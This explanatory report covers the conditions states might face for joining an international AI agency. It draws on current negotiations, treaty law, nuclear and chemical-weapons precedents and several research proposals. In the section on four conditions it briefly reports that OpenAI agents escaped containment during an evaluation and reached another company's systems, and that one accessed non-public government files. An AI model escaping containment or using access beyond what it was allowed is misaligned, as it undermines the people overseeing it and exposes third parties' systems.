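# Conditions for States Joining an International AI Agency

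## What it means to set conditions for joining an AI agency

An international AI agency would be an organization of states with some authority over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Proposals differ on what its job should be. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 of them into seven models, from panels that only assess the science to organizations that enforce standards or restrictions. Whatever job the founders choose, they have to decide which states may belong and on what terms. An accession condition is one of these terms, something a state must do, accept or promise before the existing members let it in.

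Entry conditions matter more as the agency's powers grow. A scientific panel loses little by admitting a government that does not intend to regulate its laboratories, but an inspectorate that did so would have a member it could not inspect. Yet every condition gives some government a reason to stay out, and so few states host the most advanced laboratories that the absence of one or two could defeat the agency's purpose. Much of the argument over entry terms is about how much an agency can require before it creates a holdout, a state that stays out of a regime whose success depends on its joining.

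### Where negotiations stand

As of late November 2026, no international body has the right to inspect a frontier AI laboratory. The Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica, a United States-led partnership on the chip supply chain, exist for cooperation on AI, but neither has inspectors. The most prominent call for a body with verification powers came on 21 September 2026 from Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Stubb's office, asks UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy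 Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

Twenty-two leaders signed the appeal at the launch, on behalf of 20 states and the European Commission. By 20 November the number of states had risen to 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign. The Hindustan Times noted that Britain and France were also missing from the first list, and that the appeal creates no agency, capability thresholds or testing regime. The appeal also contains no conditions for joining.

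Other leaders have since made their own proposals. On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* explained that this would be a broad treaty setting out principles and creating common institutions. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Security. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for AI risk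 management within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already told reporters that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

On 25 November the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian-sponsored draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The full Assembly takes it up in December. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. On 15 December the Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI, which its organizers hope will build support for the Global Dialogue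 on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Neither the resolution nor the plenary is a negotiation over a founding treaty, though a group of 58 legislators from 36 countries has urged the Assembly to open one on Singapore's model.

The United States is the largest holdout. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China's representative argued for restrictions and close cooperation, which is still far from accepting foreign inspectors. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that either government made any commitment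 at Bridgetown.

### How a state joins

News reports often confuse signing, ratifying and acceding to a treaty. A state that signs a treaty usually has a duty only not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Its full obligations begin with ratification, the formal declaration of consent, which in many countries first needs a vote in parliament. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but it is how a state joins a treaty or an organization that others have already founded. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may accede to a treaty only if the text allows it or the parties agree. Founders who want to set conditions for accession therefore have to write them into the text or keep a say in each case.

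Any state can join many treaties by depositing a document. In organizations, existing members more often vote on whether to admit a new one. Signing the Finnish and Norwegian appeal differs from both, because it creates no legal duty and any leader who agrees with it may sign. The United States might also agree to an AI agency through something less binding than a treaty, since *International AI Institutions* reports a trend in US policy away from treaties and toward non-binding agreements.

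It also matters which document a state has joined, as the IAEA illustrates. Article IV of the agency's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out two routes to membership. States that signed within ninety days of the Statute's opening for signature in October 1956 became initial members when they ratified it. Every later applicant needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors, now 35 states, and then the approval of the General Conference, where all members sit. The two bodies must determine that the state is "able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership", giving due consideration to its ability and willingness to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the UN Charter.

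That test does not require an applicant to give up nuclear weapons or open all its facilities to inspection. Those duties come from the separate Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their nuclear material under agreements with the IAEA. India, Pakistan and Israel joined the agency in 1957 and have never joined the treaty. They vote in the General Conference, India regularly sits on the Board, and all three admit inspectors only to particular facilities. A state can also leave the agency without leaving the treaty, as North Korea did in 1994.

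Founders can make accepting inspections a condition of membership. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention is automatically a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, so no state can vote in the organisation without accepting them. An AI agency that kept the two separate, as the IAEA does, could admit the United States and China early but have no right to enter data centres in either. If it followed the chemical weapons model, its members would have to accept inspections, but states might join much more slowly. Singapore's framework convention would probably be closer to the IAEA model, because a state could join the convention and decline the agreements that followed. The United States, for example, ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set the binding emission targets.

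### Four conditions

An AI agency could ask a state to accept inspections and to make a compute declaration, a report of its large AI chip holdings, data centres or training runs. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialized chips, so a declaration tells inspectors where to look. It also matters how early inspectors get access, because access that began only at a product's release would have come too late for several incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. Biometric Update points out that these incidents, and others that Anthropic reported, all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers.

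A second possible condition is that a state pass implementing legislation, the national law that makes a treaty's duties binding on people and firms inside the state. Private companies build most frontier models, so a government can keep its promises to an agency only if it can make those companies comply. Candidates' existing laws differ widely. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia and, according to Biometric Update, found a voluntary process at the US federal level and binding duties in California and the EU. An agency that required binding law would have to decide whether California's counts for the United States.

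Unlike legal requirements, safety standards apply to what laboratories and their models do, so a state could have an excellent law and a laboratory that fails every evaluation. Some standards are being developed. A study group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, has gone from eight work items on AI agents to 25 in a year. Its members can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave. Governments still have to decide who must comply, who checks compliance, and what happens when a laboratory or model fails.

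The most demanding condition is renunciation, which requires a state to give up certain development altogether, such as training runs above a fixed size, which some draft AI treaties would prohibit. The burden varies widely between states. Barbados could renounce frontier training and lose nothing, while the United States or China would have to stop work in which their largest companies have invested enormous sums. Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask states to do this, given "the superpower rivalry and the huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models.

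Whether a state accepts these conditions depends on what it gets in return. A membership benefit is something only members receive, such as market access, chips or a vote. Conditionality means offering such a benefit only if the state first makes specified changes. Macron came close to proposing this for AI in his video message to the Bridgetown summit, when he argued that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition for access to markets (allAfrica, 2026). Other participants proposed benefits without such conditions, including shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Russian-backed draft also calls for wider access for developing countries. The two ideas conflict, since an agency has less to bargain with if states can get chips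 and models without joining.

Withholding access from only some users is also difficult in practice. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. An agency that wanted to reserve models for the citizens of its members would face the same difficulty.

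### Three choices for every condition

The same condition can be mild or severe depending on when a state must comply. If it must comply before entry, existing members can see the result before giving it a vote, but the state bears the full burden before it joins and may give up. If it may comply after entry, more states join sooner, but existing members have already given away the main reward they can offer. A compromise is to phase in the requirements. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare their stockpiles within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for them, and had to destroy them within ten years of the treaty first taking effect in 1997. An AI agency might similarly require a list of large data centres on entry and access to training records some years later.

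Someone also has to judge whether the state has complied. Existing members can vote on it, as in the IAEA, but a vote lets them consider matters unrelated to the condition. Technical staff are harder to lobby, though they need a condition they can measure. Letting the state certify itself is easy but proves little. Some conditions are harder to verify than others. Anyone can read a statute, while renunciation requires proof that something is absent, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once copies have left its control. Trust is also lacking. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports Balakrishnan's view that lack of trust is the fundamental problem for common safeguards, and governments have not settled whether an evaluation in one jurisdiction would count in another.

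Existing members can reject a candidate that fails to meet the conditions, or admit it with fewer rights. If a member stops meeting them, they can suspend its vote, cut off its benefits or expel it. The IAEA's General Conference may suspend the rights of a persistent violator by a two-thirds majority, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention no party can be expelled. The Convention's rule makes sense because a state outside the organization is also beyond the reach of its inspectors. An AI agency that expelled a country with a frontier laboratory would no longer be able to inspect the place it most needed to watch.

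### Screening and constraining

Suppose a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it install a device that records their speed. A year later, those drivers have had fewer accidents than everyone else. The device may have made them slow down, or it may be that mostly careful drivers took the offer, because they had nothing to fear from the device, and nobody changed how they drive.

A condition for joining an agency can screen states, by admitting only those that already behave as it requires, or constrain them, by making them behave differently than they would have outside. Screening can be useful. *International AI Institutions* notes that small clubs of states can often set policy faster because their members already agree on a good deal. But screening does not make a dangerous laboratory safer. If the 32 states behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal founded an agency and renounced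 the largest training runs, nearly all of them would be promising not to do something they were not doing anyway. The same promise would constrain the United States or China, which is a large part of why it is so hard to get from them.

There are several kinds of evidence about what different conditions do. Draft treaties and founding texts show what people have proposed for AI, and formal models are used to work out which self-interested states would accept a given set of terms. The longest practical records come from arms control, safety treaties, and admission to the World Trade Organization, the OECD and the European Union, including how states behaved after joining. Statistical studies compare members with non-members across many treaties, but must account for the possibility that states that join differ from those that don't. None of this tests an AI agency directly, because no state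 has ever applied to join one that had the power to inspect. The older cases also differ from AI in ways that affect the conditions. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but an AI model can be copied without moving the original. Governments own the arsenals that disarmament treaties cover, while companies own most frontier models. The European Union can also offer candidates its single market, a far larger reward than any AI agency has yet been able to promise.

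## Entry terms written into proposals for an AI agency or treaty

The most detailed entry terms for an AI agency come from researchers and campaigners rather than governments. The terms they propose for new members depend on what they want the agency to do. An agency meant to stop the most advanced AI has to know where every large cluster of chips is. One that only checks national regulation needs access to regulators, and one that builds AI jointly mostly needs money.

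### A ban led by the United States and China

The strictest terms come from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, for decades if necessary. Its main limit is on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its V3 model. They would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with approval and monitoring.

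None of the proposal's fifteen articles covers signature, ratification or accession. The aim is for as many countries as possible to join, but the proposal does not specify who would admit them. The Executive Council, which sets overall policy and starts with two members, the United States and China, would probably decide. It acts by consensus, so either country could probably block an applicant.

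All the duties apply after a state joins. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member must declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover some university clusters as well as those of the big laboratories. Members must move these chips into declared sites, accept continuous monitoring there, and update their declaration every 90 days. If the council suspects a hidden site, the host state must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Each member also needs a national agency that can punish banned research.

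Read literally, the 120-day deadline would already have passed for a state that acceded three years after the agreement took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by starting its deadline separately for each new party.

In return, members may keep using AI chips. Only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The agency would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the council's consensus, even between members, because Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. A state that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, including any it owned before joining. A cautious government might hesitate to join on those terms even if it had no objection to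 the inspections.

The proposed ban on superintelligence would also be enforced against states that do not join. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, members may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot create obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so the proposal relies on a broad reading of the right to self-defence. It argues that a coalition led by the two powers could attract nearly every other country, using benefits first and sanctions where necessary. A state that joined under that pressure would be constrained, but the others could infer little from its membership about whether it meant to comply.

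*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its limits and inspections are much the same as the coalition draft's, and it also lacks an accession article, but it gives ordinary members far more say. Each has one vote in a conference of all parties. Five of the fifteen council seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and states from every region compete for the other ten. Amendments need the consent of every party, or at least no objection from any. Under the coalition draft, an amendment takes effect once the council agrees, so a small state could be bound by rules it had opposed.

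Small states would probably prefer ISIA, although they would have to help pay for it, whereas only council members fund the coalition. The United States and China have reason to prefer the coalition because each has a veto there, while a simple majority of ISIA's council could order an inspection on their territory over their objections.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a slower route as a hypothetical scenario. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. Other countries would then start reporting their data centres and large models voluntarily, and the binding agreement would come only in the fourth of six stages. This route would solve a problem with their main text, because founders could review several years of a country's declarations before deciding whether to trust it as a member.

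### Certifying a state's regulation

Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed a much lighter test in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would check whether a state's regulation of AI meets an agreed standard, and certify the state if it does. It would not certify companies or models, and national regulators would continue to supervise developers.

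Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards. Airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States, even if the airlines themselves are safe. They therefore have a reason to press their government for a better regulator.

Trager and colleagues propose the same pressure for AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those states. A state might have to adopt both restrictions itself before it could be certified, so the entry conditions would cover its trade with other states as well as its own laboratories.

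The hard part is agreeing on the standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute has warned that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. That matters less for certifying a state than for certifying a model, because inspectors can establish whether a state has a regulator with the power to stop a training run, and whether the regulator has ever used that power. But even a good regulator may not be enough. Scher and colleagues reject licensing schemes because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, "including regulators or an international standards body".

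The certification plan is now three years old, and several people who wrote it have since turned to verification. Trager and Ben Harack helped write a long Oxford report on the subject, published in July 2025.

The conditional AI safety treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues places its main requirements on developers rather than states. A company that used more than a set amount of training compute would have to pass audits of its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. To join, a state with a frontier laboratory would have to let the network pause development at its own companies.

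Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI put more weight on benefits in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American offer that led to the IAEA. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate export controls so that non-members could not undercut members. The plan uses conditionality much as Macron suggested at Bridgetown, with chips and AI services as the reward.

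### Buying into a joint project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, proposes that a group of governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and a small group of partners set up in 1964. The author calls the plan a work in progress and does not currently intend to pursue this line of research.

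Forethought names nine founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. The author concedes that this is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from controlling AGI alone. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is left out because including it would make it harder to bring in China. To address the same problem, Scher and colleagues would have Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections without becoming a party, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

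Any other government may join if it buys a share of the project and accepts its rules. Large companies may also invest, but they get no vote. China would be welcome as a later member but not as a founder, because the proposal assumes the United States would refuse.

The IAEA's members vote to let a state in, whereas under this proposal members would vote only to keep one out. Excluding a willing applicant is a major decision, which takes two-thirds of the votes, and members' votes depend on their shares. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Excluding an applicant would therefore require both American agreement and support from other members. Even with all eight other founders, the United States would only just reach two-thirds, at 67 percent.

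Members may train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval, and under supervision to ensure the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. That ceiling is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Members receive a share of the profits proportional to their investment, a say in decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips.

Forethought also offers generous terms to non-members in good standing, meaning states that have not attacked members and have verifiably not tried to train above the ceiling without permission. These states get some of the profits, paid access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members lose all AI-related trade. For most governments, the main reasons to join would be chips and influence. These terms are workable because the plan only requires outsiders to stay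 below the ceiling, and paying them to do so may be easier than persuading them to join. The plan does not specify who would verify that outsiders had stayed below the ceiling.

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an institution called MAGIC that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether governments would accept the ban.

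### A treaty open to every state

Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has the easiest entry terms. Any state could join without a vote by existing members. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it. For each state that joined later, it would take effect 30 days after that state deposited its papers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only after the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it.

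Members would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulate those above 10²¹, and report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips. They would also have to show that they could halt a dangerous training run quickly. They would promise only to negotiate in good faith on creating the agency later and on a protocol for letting independent evaluators into their territory.

With so few barriers, two countries without an AI industry could bring the treaty into force alone. The draft offers states with frontier laboratories nothing they could not have outside the treaty. Because Miotti wants members to spread the benefits of safe AI globally, those benefits give no state a reason to join. The draft also places no restrictions on non-members.

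Critics have since criticized both the compute limits and the reporting. Scholefield and colleagues report that Sara Hooker (2024) objected that the link between compute and capability is only an empirical pattern, so a compute limit is an uncertain guide to risk. Scher and colleagues use similar limits but argue that voluntary reporting would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti later wrote with three colleagues, still favors compute over model size as a measure because compute is easier for outsiders to monitor.

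The five proposals with the most specific terms compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who may join, and who decides | What a state must do | What members get | How outsiders fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No admission rule; the United States and China control the council | After entry: declare chips, accept inspectors, ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, punish banned research | The right to run and buy AI chips | No chip sales; possible sanctions or force |
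| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | No admission rule; 15-seat council, ten of the seats elected | Much the same, plus a share of the budget | The same, plus a vote | The same |
| Trager and colleagues | States whose regulation passes; the organization certifies them | Before certification: adopt and enforce the standard, perhaps with trade restrictions | Access to certified markets | Import bans; possibly no chips |
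| Forethought | Nine founders, then any state that invests; exclusion takes two-thirds of votes | On entry: buy shares. After: seek approval for training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Profits, votes, frontier chips | Some benefits if in good standing, otherwise no AI trade |
| Miotti | Any state, without a vote | After entry: ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, report chips, negotiate an agency | Nothing exclusive | No special treatment |

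### A middle-income state with two data centres

A country of 50 million people with two commercial data centres, each holding 20,000 H100s, could matter to an AI agency even if no local company trains frontier models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If training sped up in proportion to the number of chips, one of these data centres could do it in about 14 hours. A foreign laboratory could rent it to avoid strict rules at home.

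To join the coalition led by the United States and China, the country would sign the full agreement and declare both data centres within 120 days. The owners could keep the centres and their chips where they are if they installed monitoring equipment. A university with 24 H100s in its basement would probably have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Parliament would need to create an agency to police AI research and protect whistleblowers. A local firm that wanted to train a medium-sized model in the national language, using more than 10²² FLOP, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. ISIA would be easier to deal with here because it reviews requests itself and usually treats them as approved if it hasn't responded within 30 days.

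The country would be allowed to keep its chips and buy new ones, but would have no vote on the council. If it stayed outside the coalition, it could not easily replace its chips, which typically last only a few years, so its data centres would gradually become useless even if nobody threatened them.

Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the country would pass an AI law, fund a regulator and let the International AI Organization examine both. It would not have to give an international body a list of its chips unless the agreed standard required one. Because the country has no frontier developer, its regulator would mostly deal with the data centres and their foreign customers. Once the country was certified, its exporters could keep selling products made with AI to other certified states.

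The cost of certification to a country depends on which other countries are certified. If the United States and China were both certified, the country would give up little trade. If the United States refused to take part, the country might have to block American AI products to keep its certificate, which few middle-income countries could afford. Early members would face the highest cost, so every country would have a reason to wait for the large economies to join first.

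Under Forethought's plan, the country would not have to sign anything. At the same speed, one of its data centres would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so it could stay in good standing with almost no effort. It would get access to the project's models and a small share of the profits. The plan reserves 10 percent of the shares for countries in good standing, with half of that divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, this one would receive about 0.06 percent of all shares.

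To buy new frontier chips, a country would have to become a member of the project and invest in it. Forethought names no minimum stake, but only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would get a board seat. If the project raised $1 trillion, which Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade, a seat would cost more than $10 billion. A country joining for the chips would probably buy a small stake and have little influence over how the project used its AGI.

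### Terms that no government has accepted

These proposals are good evidence of what their authors think an agency would need. Nearly all of them use chips as the main reward or threat. Trager and colleagues propose export controls, for example, and Forethought proposes offering frontier hardware. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors read and cite one another and sometimes write together. Miotti worked on both the compute cap and MAGIC, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford verification report.

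States might not sign on these terms. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Forethought calls the specifics of its proposal "almost certainly off-base". Its 52 percent American share is a guess about what Washington would demand, and no American official has confirmed that this would be enough.

Most of the proposals also need the United States to take part, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. A coalition without it could still withhold the machines and components that chipmakers buy from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Forethought lists this threat among the ways the coalition's founders might push the United States to join, but admits that such demands are far outside what is likely today.

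## Political and technical entry rules in the AI bodies that already exist

Governments have already joined several AI bodies on much lighter terms than those in the researchers' drafts. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) accepts any state that wants to join. Pax Silica admits partners that are important to the chip supply chain. The Council of Europe's AI convention commits states to respect human rights and democracy when they use AI. None of the three inspects laboratories, so they show only how founders choose members when membership requires little.

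### WAICO's open door

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent organization based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The summary mentions no political or technical test for members, no voting rule and no procedure for later applicants.

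Eight more countries signed in late July, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam signed the next day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the total as 38 and said China hoped more countries would join, the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported. China has also invited the United States and the European Commission.

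China calls all 38 states founding members, although most have only signed the agreement. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November, according to the text of its decision. Guo said that no other state had ratified earlier. Russia was second, or close to it. On 18 November, the Russian state news service Vesti reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that Russia's foreign ministry would notify China.

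It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk (2026), a Russian business news site, reported that it takes effect on 26 November, but gave the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. Neither the Chinese ministry's summary nor the ratification decision specifies how many ratifications the agreement needs. On 9 November, Guo was still talking about preparations to set up the organization.

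WAICO can admit any state because membership requires so little. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The RCC is a regional communications body, and six of its members, including Russia and Kazakhstan, were among the first signatories. A government could do all of this without having an AI regulator or knowing what its companies were training. On the evidence so far, joining WAICO involves no screening and places no constraints on states.

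### Pax Silica's chosen partners

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a declaration on securing supplies of minerals, energy, chips and computing power. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among its early partners. The declaration is a political statement rather than a treaty, so states join by signing it and do not need to ratify it. In practice, the United States decides which states to admit. Ten states were the first to sign the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026.

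The partnership seems to select states for what they can contribute and for their willingness to work with the United States. American officials describe the partners as trusted, but they need not be democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which joined in January 2026, are not, though both have cheap energy and a great deal of money to spend on data centres. India, which joined in February, has a large pool of engineers. These criteria make sense for building a supply chain, but they would be a poor guide for an inspectorate, which most needs access to the states its founders trust least.

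### The Council of Europe's values and vetoes

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention was open to the Council's members, the EU and eleven other states that had helped draft the text, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

Any other state needs an invitation from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which Article 31 allows only after the convention has taken effect and every party has consented. A single party can therefore keep an applicant out. The convention's preamble refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024), but the convention has no test for deciding which states do, so each party could judge an applicant such as China by its own standard.

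The duties mostly concern how governments use AI. Parties must make sure AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine elections, courts or other democratic institutions. They must also give people a way to complain when a system seriously affects their rights, and set up their own body to oversee compliance. Each party reports on its progress to a conference of all the parties, which has no power to inspect.

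Frontier laboratories could easily fall outside the convention's strictest rules, which cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a government must address the risks but may choose how, and must declare its choice. The EU made such a declaration when it ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Governments may also exempt activities that protect national security. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 happened during testing, so a government could argue that the convention did not apply to them.

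The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 but is not a member, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists no date of entry into force beside its ratification. Nobody can accede under Article 31 until the convention takes effect, so no application has yet been decided on the values test.

Shared values have also not been enough to secure the commitment of the United States, the state that matters most. It signed on the first day, under President Biden, but the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI.

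### Scoring fifteen bodies

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify these differences. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the Shanghai signing, so they scored WAICO on its proposed design.

They compared fifteen AI organizations, laws and declarations. For each one they recorded the entry rule and scored the breadth of membership from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal). They also rated how much working machinery each one had on a scale of 0 to 5. A body earned a point if it had published a charter, and further points for permanent staff, its own funding, a procedure for making decisions and a settled list of members. Finally, they read the founding text and gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles,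 five of which they combined into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index ranges from −2 to +3. A body that gave full weight to sovereignty, development and openness, and half weight to each of rights and safety, would score 3 − 1 = +2. Eight of the fifteen cases scored as follows.

| Body or text | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery (0–5) |
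|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | Open to all states | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all states | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all states | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
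| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it combine universal membership, no values test and a focus on development. They think WAICO fits best as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a common position to take to larger forums.

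The empty corner depends on some close scoring judgements. UNESCO has universal membership too, and its recommendation scores +1.0, which is half a point, the smallest step on the scale, below China's 2023 initiative. If a second reader had given UNESCO's text slightly more credit for sovereignty or slightly less for rights, the two would have tied. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether different people would give the same scores, and that WAICO's score comes from broad statements of intention, while some of the other bodies have negotiated legal texts.

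Subtracting one set of principles from another also loses information. The UN's score of zero could mean that its text gives equal weight to both sides or that it emphasizes neither. For an AI agency, the bigger problem is that the index counts safety and rights together. An inspectorate that dealt only with dangerous models and ignored how governments treated their citizens would still move towards the Western end of the scale. The index therefore can't help settle whether an agency can pursue safety without a position on human rights, which is the point in dispute when choosing between political and technical conditions.

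The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, one of the fifteen cases, is an agreement among governments to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. It has the same orientation score as the Global Partnership on AI, but Guey and colleagues classify it as a club without a values test, and both the United States and China signed it. The declaration contained no duties that an inspector could check, so it shows only that rivals can talk about safety together.

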